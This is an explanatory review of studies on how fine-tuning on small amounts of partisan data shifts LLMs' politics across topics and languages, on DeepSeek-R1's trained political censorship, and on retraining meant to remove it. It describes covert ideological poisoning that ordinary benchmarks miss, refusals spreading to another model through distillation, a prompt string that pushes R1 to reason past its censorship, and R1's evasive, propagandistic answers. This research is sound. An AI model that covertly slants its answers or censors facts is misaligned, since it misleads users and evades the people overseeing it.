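In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on one topic changes its answers on others, in which case partisan training would not need examples for every view. They took survey questions from the Pew Research Center and had GPT-4 write about 6,000 similar ones on six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 also wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, with instructions to stay under 100 words and not to name the political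 leaning.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, an older Meta model with 7 billion weights, each on about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic. Before training, they removed any question that touched on the other five topics, so that a copy trained on immigration, for example, could not learn a view on crime from questions about immigrants and crime. Afterwards they asked each copy about all six topics, and GPT-4 labeled the answers left, neutral or right.

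A model's score on a topic is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones. For example, 17% of Llama 2's original answers on the economy leaned right and 83% leaned left, which gives a score of -0.66. The paper's appendix lists the shares for each copy. For training on right-leaning answers about crime and guns, they give these scores:

| Topic of the questions | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after |
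|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | -0.06 | +0.86 | -0.11 | +0.92 |
| Economy and inequality | -0.66 | +0.27 | -0.78 | +0.80 |
| Gender and sexuality | -0.78 | -0.35 | -0.85 | +0.34 |
| Immigration | -0.02 | -0.02 | -0.29 | +0.71 |
| Race | -0.83 | -0.02 | -0.82 | +0.63 |
| Science | 0.00 | +0.01 | -0.52 | +0.50 |

Chen and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both generalize ideology to unrelated topics. For rightward training, this describes GPT-3.5 well but Llama 2 only in part. GPT-3.5 moved from left to right on every topic after training on right-leaning answers about only one. One copy of Llama 2 moved right on the economy, race and gender but did not move on immigration or science. Another copy, trained on right-leaning answers about immigration, moved left on guns, from -0.06 to -0.25.

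Leftward training spread more evenly. After training on left-leaning answers about guns, Llama 2 gave left-leaning answers on immigration 85% of the time, up from 50%. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4 wrote weaker right-leaning examples on some topics. When GPT-4 labeled its own answers on gender and sexuality, it gave the intended label to 98% of the left-leaning answers but only 43% of the right-leaning ones. It called most of the remaining right-leaning answers neutral. Weaker examples can't explain the results for guns, where 88% of the right-leaning answers got the intended label.

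Fine-tuning may also have pushed Llama 2 to the left whatever the examples were about. Chen and colleagues trained a copy on Alpaca, a general collection of 52,000 instructions and answers, and that copy also moved left. A similar drift may have counteracted the right-leaning examples. The two copies trained on opposite answers about guns ended up 0.74 points apart on immigration, so the training did affect that topic even though the table shows no change.

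According to the paper's appendix, the questions also came with an instruction to give a response that reflects "a distinct political ideology" and states a position clearly. The scores therefore show which side a model takes when told to take one, and someone who asks about gun laws without that instruction might get a milder answer.

GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it may have been recognizing its own partisan style. Three people who labeled a sample of answers agreed with GPT-4 fairly well. Chen and colleagues also gave the retrained models the statements from the Political Compass Test and had another company's model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judge the replies. Right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89 points, depending on the topic of the training data, but moved Llama 2 by only 0.03 to 0.34. Left-leaning training moved Llama 2 by at least 0.52 points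 for every topic, so the uneven pattern does not depend on GPT-4's judgment.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on smaller sets of answers about gender and sexuality to find out how few were enough. With 100 left-leaning answers, the model's scores on race and the economy came close to -1, the lowest possible, and its score on immigration fell to about -0.7. With 100 right-leaning answers, its scores on race and the economy rose substantially, but its score on immigration barely changed until they added more answers. A hundred answers of this length total fewer than 10,000 words. If GPT-4's labels are accurate, fewer than half of the 100 right-leaning answers clearly leaned right.

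They also mixed 1,000 partisan answers with all 52,000 Alpaca examples, so that about 2% of the training data was partisan. The model still moved substantially in the intended direction, so the ordinary examples did not cancel the effect of the partisan ones. The experiment didn't test whether fewer than 1,000 partisan answers would also work in a mixture this large. The result matters most for companies that don't intend to give their models a political lean, because a small group of like-minded people writing a fraction of the example answers might be enough to create one.

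Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to sway, but their evidence is thin. They compared four models that differ in much more than size, and they had to assume that GPT-3.5 was the largest. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 moved less than the 7-billion-weight version, which they attribute to the larger model's stronger initial lean to the left.

A model's starting point limits how far it can move in each direction. GPT-3.5 began at -0.78 on the economy, so it could move at most 0.22 points left but 1.78 points right. A larger shift to the right therefore doesn't mean that right-wing views are easier to install. Many current models also start left of center. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test of six leading models in which 80% of GPT-5.5's responses contained only left-leaning arguments. Google's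 Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving both sides 93% of the time. Even models marketed as conservative leaned left. The cost of fine-tuning is unlikely to be the reason, since RightWingGPT cost so little.

Later studies have found the same spread in other models. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned four models on six topics, using a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. It then compared the activity of the models' neurons, or small internal units, before and after training to distinguish those involved in politics generally from those tied to one topic.

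The best evidence from a more capable model comes from *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on left-leaning questions and answers about economics, and another on right-leaning ones. The answers were factually defensible and passed content moderation, but the two copies still moved by similar amounts in opposite directions on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste.

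Graham and colleagues measured two properties of this shift. Breadth is how far it extends to topics absent from the training data. Amplification is how much further fine-tuning moves the model than few-shot prompting, which places the same examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Prompting shifted the model in the same direction as fine-tuning, but much less, so a developer could use a prompt to get an early indication of what training would do. Some of the fine-tuned models' answers endorsed political violence or a connection between race and IQ, topics far from economics.

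Routine checks would probably miss such a change, because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 3, and it persisted when Graham and colleagues mixed the partisan examples with generic data. It also appeared in tests that used no AI judge, which removes the main doubt about GPT-4's role in the earlier work by Chen and colleagues. An organization that wants an assistant to favor low taxes might therefore get one that also favors tougher policies on crime.

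### Other languages and other kinds of answer

Nearly all of this work was done in English. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) examines whether partisan training in English also changes a model's answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian. If a model's opinions were separate in each language, the training would change only its English answers.

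Weeber and colleagues took their examples from the election manifestos of parties in seven English-speaking countries, including the United States, Ireland and South Africa. Political scientists had already labeled the sentences by subject. The researchers drew 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements and turned each into a request to agree or disagree. The preferred answer agreed with statements from the side the model was being trained toward and disagreed with statements from the other side. Each statement appeared twice, with the two options in opposite orders, which made 20,000 examples for each direction of training.

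This design addresses several problems with questionnaires. Agreement was the preferred answer in exactly half the examples, so a model could not do well by agreeing with everything. It also could not do well by always picking the first option. The left-leaning and right-leaning datasets had the same format and differed in which answers they rewarded.

Weeber and colleagues applied DPO with LoRA to two models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They tested the models on 239 statements from European websites that match voters with parties. Each statement came in 72 combinations of wording and instructions, and each model answered every combination 30 times, giving 516,240 answers per model and language.

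Both models moved in the intended direction on most issues, and they moved further to the right than to the left because they had started on the left. The shift was nearly the same size in all five languages. Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages after training, and after right-leaning training Llama 3.1 showed one, on expanding the welfare state. English examples were therefore enough to change a model's politics in German or Italian too. However, all five are Western languages with plenty of training text, and Weeber and colleagues caution that Chinese or Arabic might behave differently.

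Weeber and colleagues sorted the manifesto statements into left and right in two ways. One used a standard left-right scale from political science. The other kept only statements about the eight policy issues in the test, such as migration and environmental protection, and it produced larger shifts. They suspect that the first method included too many subjects unrelated to the test. If so, changes in these models' views on one topic do not carry over freely to others, and a dataset still works best on the issues it covers. Llama 2's uneven results on immigration and science also suggest this.

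The training may have made the models less reliable at giving clear answers. The share of answers that clearly agreed or disagreed with the statement fell from 98% to 87% in French, but only from 99% to 96% in English. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models trained on English examples may sometimes have replied in English to a question in another language, or refused more often. But the figures from before training are averages over six models, and those from after it are averages over four retrained versions of just two models, so some of the drop may come from the change of models.

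Weeber and colleagues also had the models write short opinion statements on subjects such as privatization, public healthcare and police powers, and a larger Llama model judged which side each text favored. Nearly all the models still leaned left, including the ones trained toward the right. Even models that had moved to the right when they agreed or disagreed with statements usually wrote left-leaning texts. But the right-trained models leaned left less strongly than the originals on nearly every issue, and the left-trained models leaned left most strongly.

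RightWingGPT and the models in Chen and colleagues' study did write right-leaning text. The most likely explanation is that their training data contained whole articles or written answers, which gave conservative reasons as well as conclusions. The manifesto pairs trained a model only to prefer agreement or disagreement. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differ in their models, training methods and ways of scoring text. Researchers could test it by training two copies of one model on the same positions, one with only agreement and disagreement and the other with full arguments, and then asking both to write about the same issues.

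## What DeepSeek-R1's censorship consists of

Censorship can stop a model from answering or keep the central facts out of its answer, whereas training on partisan answers changes which side the model takes. The best-known case is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with downloadable weights. R1 is a reasoning model, so it normally writes out its reasoning before its answer, and users can read both. The American company Perplexity later retrained it as R1 1776 to answer the questions it avoided. What that retraining had to undo depends on what R1 withholds and whether the restriction is in the model or in the online service around it.

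### What Chinese law requires

China's government leaves much of its online censorship to private companies, which must remove banned material from their platforms or risk fines and closure. In 2023 it extended this system to chatbots with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main provisions. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before it opens to the public. A total of 238 services registered in 2024. Under Article 21, violators face penalties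 set by existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data.

Companies must also ensure their training data is lawful, and must prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. The law therefore gives developers reason to change the model itself as well as filter its output.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused to answer about 36% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused. About 22% of the DeepSeek model's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

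On 30 less sensitive topics, the gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller, so weaker technology cannot explain most of the gap on more sensitive ones. The timing also suggests that the rules played a part. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM, a Chinese model, from before the rules took effect. It refused 10% of the time, while the three later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. But a single early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not show that the rules caused the refusals.

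### Filters around the model and training inside it

A company can censor a model with an external filter that blocks certain questions and answers, or by training the model to avoid a topic. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained behavior but not the filter.

The form of a refusal is a clue to its source. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish error messages, canned denials that recur word for word, and refusals the model composes. They attribute errors and canned denials to filters, and composed refusals to fine-tuning. They call all three hard censorship, as opposed to soft censorship, in which the model answers but leaves out or plays down key facts. The form is an imperfect clue because a model can also learn a stock sentence in training, as R1 did with its apology describing itself as an assistant that gives "helpful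 and harmless responses".

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that R1 still censors its answers when it is downloaded and run without DeepSeek's website. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three other models had not flagged as harmful. Some came from Reddit and Twitter, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. R1 openly refused to answer 2.7% of the questions and gave stock answers favorable to China for the rest. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times and that the Communist Party would bring about reunification.

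Those questions cannot show how often R1 censors in general, because Naseh and colleagues kept only the ones it censored. They therefore had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. Its lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958 to 1962.

R1 censored its answers to direct questions, but Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when it summarized or translated articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet. A filter for forbidden words would probably have blocked many of those articles, so this is further evidence that the censorship comes from training.

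QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when run locally, but the version on its official website was much stricter. A Chinese developer can therefore publish weights with little of this censorship and still restrict its own service. DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of the same questions. The comparison exaggerates the difference between V3 and R1 because the questions were selected based on R1's behavior, but it suggests that R1's later training added to the censorship.

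### The audit of 646 topics

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its answers. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a news organization that archives articles censored in China, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. They also asked it about 20 neutral topics, such as the September 11 attacks, global warming and the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. They used DeepSeek's own paid service in February and March 2025, so their results reflect any filter on that service as well as what the model had learned.

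To find answers that avoided the question, they counted how many words from the topic's name appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

$$\text{relevance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{topic words in the answer}}{\text{topic words in the reasoning}}$$

A score of zero means that the reasoning mentioned the topic and the answer did not. The counts were:

| Result | Sensitive topics | Neutral topics |
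|---|---|---|
| Error message ("Content Exists Risk") | 4 | 0 |
| Blank reply | 8 | 0 |
| On-topic reasoning, answer with a score of zero | 72 | 0 |
| Any other answer | 562 | 20 |
| **Total** | **646** | **20** |

DeepSeek-R1 returned errors or blank replies on 1.9% of the sensitive topics and gave answers that dropped the subject on another 11.1%. These answers mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. They were more common for specific events than for general issues. Censorship rates were highest for law enforcement, politics and history, and zero for technology and the environment.

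The control group had only 20 neutral topics. If R1 had censored neutral topics at the same 13% rate, a set of that size would still show no censorship about 6% of the time. The neutral requests also left out the words "in China", so subject was not the only difference between them and the others. The relevance scores are stronger evidence because they were significantly lower for sensitive topics, both for events and for general issues.

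Qiu and colleagues then looked for subtler omissions. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given, and compared it with R1's actual answer. In answers about events, R1 often left out words such as "transparency", "fact" and "policy". It used "oversight" less often than V3 on 18 topics and more often on 5. In answers about general issues, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3. Qiu and colleagues note that both words are among the most common in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

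This part of the audit is weaker because some of the difference between the two models' wording probably comes from the different tasks they received. The words most often missing from R1's answers include "review", "dimension", "objective" and "suggestion", as one would expect if V3 had treated the reasoning as a text to evaluate. Words like "innovation" are also common in ordinary Chinese policy writing.

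The audit's total of 13% is far below the rates that Naseh and colleagues found. The teams' different definitions of censorship explain the gap better than Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that the earlier team used smaller distilled models with stricter moderation. Naseh and colleagues found their high rates in the full R1 and almost no censorship in the distilled models. They counted a stock pro-government answer as censorship, whereas Qiu and colleagues' main count includes an answer only if it leaves out every word of the topic. An answer that Taiwan has always been Chinese isn't counted, because it mentions Taiwan. The 646 topics also included many stories about schools, culture and the pandemic that may matter less to the authorities than Taiwan does.

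Another small test supports this explanation. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read R1's answers to 32 sensitive questions in Chinese. R1 refused none of them, but 78% of its answers repeated the framing of official propaganda and 34% contained factual errors. A retrained R1 that never refuses could therefore still give the government's account, and counting refusals would not detect this.

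### A benchmark on Taiwan

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in English and in traditional Chinese characters, such as who governs it and whether it is a country. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty of the Republic of China, which is Taiwan's official name, and avoid phrases used by Beijing. Some of the scores were:

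| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Grok 3 | 5/10 | 6/10 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5/10 | 1/10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the scoring reflects a position on the dispute. A reply that described both governments' claims without endorsing either could fail, so the benchmark measures stance as well as censorship. This may help explain Mistral's low scores. Still, R1 also failed the simple questions about Taiwan's capital and its president.

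Because DeepSeek Chat did worse in English, Ko suggests that its developers may have tuned it to spread Beijing's position abroad. The evidence is four questions that the model passed in Chinese and failed in English. Ko reports a p-value of 0.046, but the test behind it is unreliable with so few questions. An exact test gives 0.125, so chance could easily have produced the difference.

### What models from other countries withhold

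Russian and American models also refuse some political questions. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models, in the six official languages of the United Nations, to describe 2,371 political figures. Of 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals. DeepSeek-V2.5, which is older than R1, and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often when asked about people born in China, and two Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

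Noels and colleagues conclude from this that models withhold information mostly for the sake of a domestic audience. Their results support this for the Chinese, Russian and Google models just named, but many of the other models showed no clear home-country pattern. Gemini's refusals were also largely error messages from its filters. A version of Gemini with most filters off refused much less, although it was a different release.

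The test for soft censorship was whether a model left out praise or accusations that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but left out a good deal about them. Anthropic's Claude also had a high rate of omissions. However, the models with the most omissions tended to write shorter answers, which contain fewer details. On crimes, the models reached the 80% threshold for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so those results for China are based on very few people.

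Comparing different politicians leaves open whether a model is avoiding a country or just avoiding controversial people. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, got around this by changing only the place names and the word for the government in each request. All the requests concerned lawful, peaceful activity, such as writing a political statement or organizing a petition. These are the shares that the models refused in English:

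| Developers | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused requests to organize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. Political scientists have found the same pattern in China's censorship of social media, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses collective action. The models were less selective and also refused 42% of the requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone.

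When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and other countries shrank by about 42 percentage points, partly because the models deflected more, for instance by sending the user to official channels. They deflected in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones. An audit that counted only refusals would make the models look more open in Chinese than they were.

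Serving a domestic audience cannot explain why the US models' refusals also centered on China. Nearly all of these refusals were responses to requests to organize people, so the models may have refused because of the danger an organizer would face there. Alternatively, Chinese censorship may affect foreign models through the text they are trained on. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of this bias in every model it tested. Fortune (2026) notes that recent research on this question does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models.

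### Reasoning that stops at once

When R1 censors an answer, it often skips its reasoning. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined this in a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1. When asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the model opened its reasoning section, closed it immediately and gave a stock refusal.

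They tested the pattern on 300 responses, half of them refusals. The reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. By those figures, nearly two-thirds of the other answers had empty reasoning too. Some of these were short replies to harmless questions, and others were longer statements of the Chinese government's position. Empty reasoning is therefore a poor way to identify refusals, though it may help researchers find official statements that the model has memorized.

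Skipping the reasoning does not by itself make the model refuse. When Rager and colleagues forced it to answer 100 harmless questions without reasoning, it refused only three, including one about types of tea. Its refusals therefore seem to depend more on the topic than on whether it reasons first.

The same model could also describe the 1989 protests, including students' role in leading them. It had therefore kept at least some information about an event it normally refused to discuss, and retraining may only need to make that information available. The model may have less information about some other censored subjects, and a model retrained to answer may fill the gaps with invented details.

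R1's reasoning on sensitive requests is not always empty. Qiu and colleagues received on-topic reasoning for every sensitive request that got a reply. Ko quotes reasoning from R1 that includes a reminder to convey the One China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. The studies used different services, languages and possibly versions of R1, any of which could explain why their results differ.

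### How the restriction reached an American model

Rager and colleagues studied a version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's outputs, a process called distillation, to pass on R1's reasoning ability. Meta had trained the original Llama in the United States. The retrained model refused questions about Taiwan, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system that the original answered. Both models have the same architecture and pretraining, so Chinese text in the pretraining data cannot explain the difference. Distillation most likely transferred Chinese political restrictions from R1 to Llama.

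*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that both R1 and the original Llama 3.1 refused some political requests that showed negligible malicious intent. Retraining therefore added refusals on subjects sensitive in China to a model that already refused some political requests.

Researchers disagree about how much it added. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to the same 70-billion-weight model and found censorship in only about 15 answers (0.15%). None of those answers had the empty reasoning that Rager and colleagues saw in nearly every refusal. Five other models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored at most 0.3% of their answers. Most of the few refusals were about Tiananmen Square.

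Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Rager and colleagues searched for topics that the model would refuse, had it write six requests about each, and counted a topic as refused if at least half of them failed. This method can show that a restriction exists, but not how often an ordinary user would meet it. Naseh and colleagues used a fixed list of questions, most of them written by people. But both teams asked about many of the same subjects, and the differences in method don't fully explain why one found widespread refusals and the other almost none. The transfer seems real for Tiananmen, but its extent on other subjects is uncertain.

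A controlled experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows how little data such a transfer needs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen on 1,000 examples of reasoning plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, then tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan. With 10 added answers, chosen at random, the model gave censored answers to 82% of the test questions. With 30, the rate was 95.5%. When they replaced R1's stock answers with the same refusal every time, 10 examples raised the rate to 98.5%.

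The 30 answers made up about 3% of the training examples, close to the 2% of partisan answers that shifted Llama 2 in Chen and colleagues' mixed dataset. The number of examples here was far smaller, though. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1, so a small share of stock answers left in by accident might have been enough to pass on a restriction. Rager and colleagues could not tell from the model's behavior whether its developers had intended the refusals.

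Qwen is a weaker test case than Llama because it is also a Chinese model, so the added answers may have strengthened a tendency it already had. Repeating the experiment on Llama would help settle this. Adding more answers about Taiwan also increased censorship on other subjects sensitive in China, and made the model skip its reasoning more often on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. Scores on three mathematics and science tests barely fell, so ordinary tests gave little sign of the change, as with Graham and colleagues' partisan models.

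## Removing the censorship from DeepSeek-R1

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American AI search company Perplexity published a retrained copy that answers the questions the original avoided. It named the copy R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence, and let anyone download the weights. Perplexity reported that the censorship was gone and that the model reasoned as well as before. Outside tests mostly support the claim about censorship, but the old refusals came back in a compressed copy of a smaller version.

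### How Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity first had experts list about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. It then built a classifier to recognize text about those topics in several languages and used it to search users' questions. According to the company's description, reproduced in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, Perplexity kept a question only if the classifier flagged it with high confidence and the user had agreed to its use in training. It also dropped questions that contained personal details, which left about 40,000 prompts.

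The classifier evaluated each question without R1's reply, so some of the 40,000 may be questions that R1 would have answered properly anyway.

Each prompt also needed a good answer, with reasoning for the model to imitate. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity found obtaining these one of the hardest parts of the work and has not disclosed their source. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the training as fine-tuning on curated question-answer pairs. The source of the answers matters because, if this was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whatever they said about Taiwan or Tibet.

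One of Perplexity's examples, reported by eWeek, is a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included the risk of China retaliating with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

For a broader test, Perplexity wrote more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized answer. Perplexity also reports on the model's download page, *R1 1776*, that scores in mathematics and reasoning were on par with the original's. The company made these measurements itself, and the censorship test covers evasion rather than accuracy, so a model could pass it with a frank, detailed answer that gets the dates wrong.

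This was a much larger job than the partisan fine-tuning that Agiza and colleagues did on one graphics card. The full R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each. Holding them in memory takes 17 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each, and training takes more. But 40,000 prompts is a small dataset for a model of this size. Perplexity may not have needed that many, but none of its published tests compares the result with training on fewer.

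### What outside tests found

Naseh and colleagues used Perplexity's API to ask R1 1776 their 10,030 questions, all of which the original R1 had censored. R1 1776 censored none of them, which by the researchers' definition means that it never refused or gave a stock pro-government answer.

They also compared its answers with those of the original R1, which they had prompted to answer without censorship. R1 usually skips its reasoning when it censors an answer, so they added a string to each prompt that made it start reasoning. This method, which changes no weights, produced an uncensored answer to 97.86% of the questions. Of the 215 failures, 13 were plain refusals. In the other 202, the model reasoned at length and then declined to answer.

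Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate for 600 of the questions. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5%. In one of the published examples, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither, though he did sign the manifesto.

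A split of 58 to 42 over 600 comparisons is unlikely to be chance. But the judges only picked the better of two answers, so the figures don't show how many mistakes either model made. The judges also relied on their own knowledge of some fairly obscure people. Still, the comparison suggests that retraining taught R1 1776 to answer but didn't always give it correct facts. The original R1, with the same pretraining and a nudge to start reasoning, seems to have done better.

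A less formal test had a worse result for Perplexity. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the free version of R1 1776 handled most contentious questions with more nuance in English, but that its Chinese answers were largely unchanged. In Chinese, it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China "since ancient times". It also praised the Chinese government's record in Xinjiang and attributed accusations of human rights abuses there to ideological bias. The article doesn't give the number of questions, and it came out in early March, before Perplexity fixed an API fault that could account for some of these answers.

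### The refusals that came back

Rager and colleagues found this fault when they audited a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights. It is a retrained copy of the Llama model into which DeepSeek had distilled R1. They ran it once with 16-bit weights and once with the weights quantized to 8 bits, which halves the memory needed.

The 8-bit copy refused to discuss ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China, including Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, COVID-19 and censorship. The 16-bit copy refused none of them. The difference appeared in both English and Chinese. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 16-bit copy reasoned about the question and described the protests, while the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and apologized.

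The audit's threshold for counting a topic as refused was half the requests on it, so a model that "refused none" may still have refused a few individual requests.

Perplexity's API also censored its answers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the API was running a quantized version of the model, whereas the company had evaluated the unquantized version during development. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025. The paper doesn't give the model's size.

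The paper's introduction can mislead a reader on this point. It describes "a substantial body of refusals" in R1 1776 but doesn't mention the precision, which makes it sound as though the retraining had failed. The abstract and the results section attribute those refusals to the quantized model. The outside tests of R1 1776 described so far are:

| Version of R1 1776 | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
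| 70 billion weights, 16-bit | Rager and colleagues | Refused none of the ten groups of topics |
| 70 billion weights, 8-bit | Rager and colleagues | Refused all ten |
| Perplexity's API, before the fix | Rager and colleagues | Censorship similar to the 8-bit copy's |
| Perplexity's free version, by early March 2025 | China Media Project | Chinese answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang largely unchanged |
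| Perplexity's API, date not given | Naseh and colleagues | Censored none of 10,030 questions |

The two API results conflict unless Naseh and colleagues ran their test after the fix. That is plausible, since their paper appeared in May.

Rounding a model's weights can weaken the effect of retraining. Suppose a group of weights lies between -0.1 and 0.1. Eight bits allow 256 levels, so the levels are about 0.0008 apart. If retraining raised a weight by 0.0001, the new weight has roughly a seven-in-eight chance of rounding to the same level as the old one, which cancels the change. Otherwise, the rounded weight moves a full level, about eight times as far as retraining moved it. On average, rounding preserves the change but makes it much noisier. If retraining had made answering only slightly more likely than refusing, this noise might be enough to make refusing more likely again. Rager and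 colleagues did not measure how far Perplexity's training moved the weights, so this is only a possible explanation.

The wording of the refusals is a better clue, because the 8-bit copy repeated the stock apology of DeepSeek's own model. Random damage to the weights would be more likely to produce confused answers than another company's standard apology, so the retrained weights must still have contained what the model needed to produce it. The audit also covered an 8-bit copy of Meta's original Llama 3.3, which refused none of these Chinese topics, so rounding alone does not seem to create such refusals.

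Perplexity's training had probably outweighed the old behavior without erasing it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly describes R1's censorship in general as a part of the model's learned behavior that retraining can partly edit, rather than a removable layer over a neutral core.

All of this evidence comes from one somewhat unusual retrained model, though. The 70-billion-weight model had learned its censorship secondhand, through distillation, and probably less thoroughly than R1 itself. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, considered using DeepSeek's version of it in their experiments, but left it out because it made false statements much less often than the full R1. The censorship also returned only partly, since the 8-bit R1 1776 answered requests about protests and subversive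 content that DeepSeek's model had refused.

A better test would be to quantize several retrained models to different levels and by different methods, and count each version's refusals. The results would also be useful because many people run quantized models. Hugging Face, which hosts R1 1776, lists 12 quantized versions of the full-size model.

### Microsoft's larger attempt

In April 2025, Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, another retrained version of the full R1. Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples in several languages on topics where people had reported bias, nearly nine times the number of prompts Perplexity used. It added 110,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public training set, that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. According to Microsoft's (2025) summary of the training data, the company finished collecting the data and first trained on it in March, the month before the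 release.

Microsoft tested its own model, MAI-DS-R1, and Perplexity's R1 1776 on 3,300 prompts, in 11 languages, that R1 had blocked. On the *MAI-DS-R1* download page, Microsoft writes that its model "blocked 99.3% of samples". This is evidently a slip for "unblocked", since Microsoft praises the model on the same page for answering questions that the original would not. R1 1776 matched that rate, which is good evidence that Perplexity's training worked, because Microsoft had no reason to flatter a rival's model. Microsoft's much larger dataset therefore did not unblock more questions, though its model scored higher on an internal measure of how relevant the answers were.

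The two models differed more in their side effects. Microsoft reports that R1 1776 did significantly worse on a set of school mathematics problems in Chinese, an exception to Perplexity's claim that reasoning had not suffered. MAI-DS-R1 did not. It also produced less harmful content than R1 1776 or the original R1 on a test of 320 dangerous or objectionable requests, probably because of the added safety examples. A developer can therefore train a model both to answer more political questions and to refuse more harmful requests.

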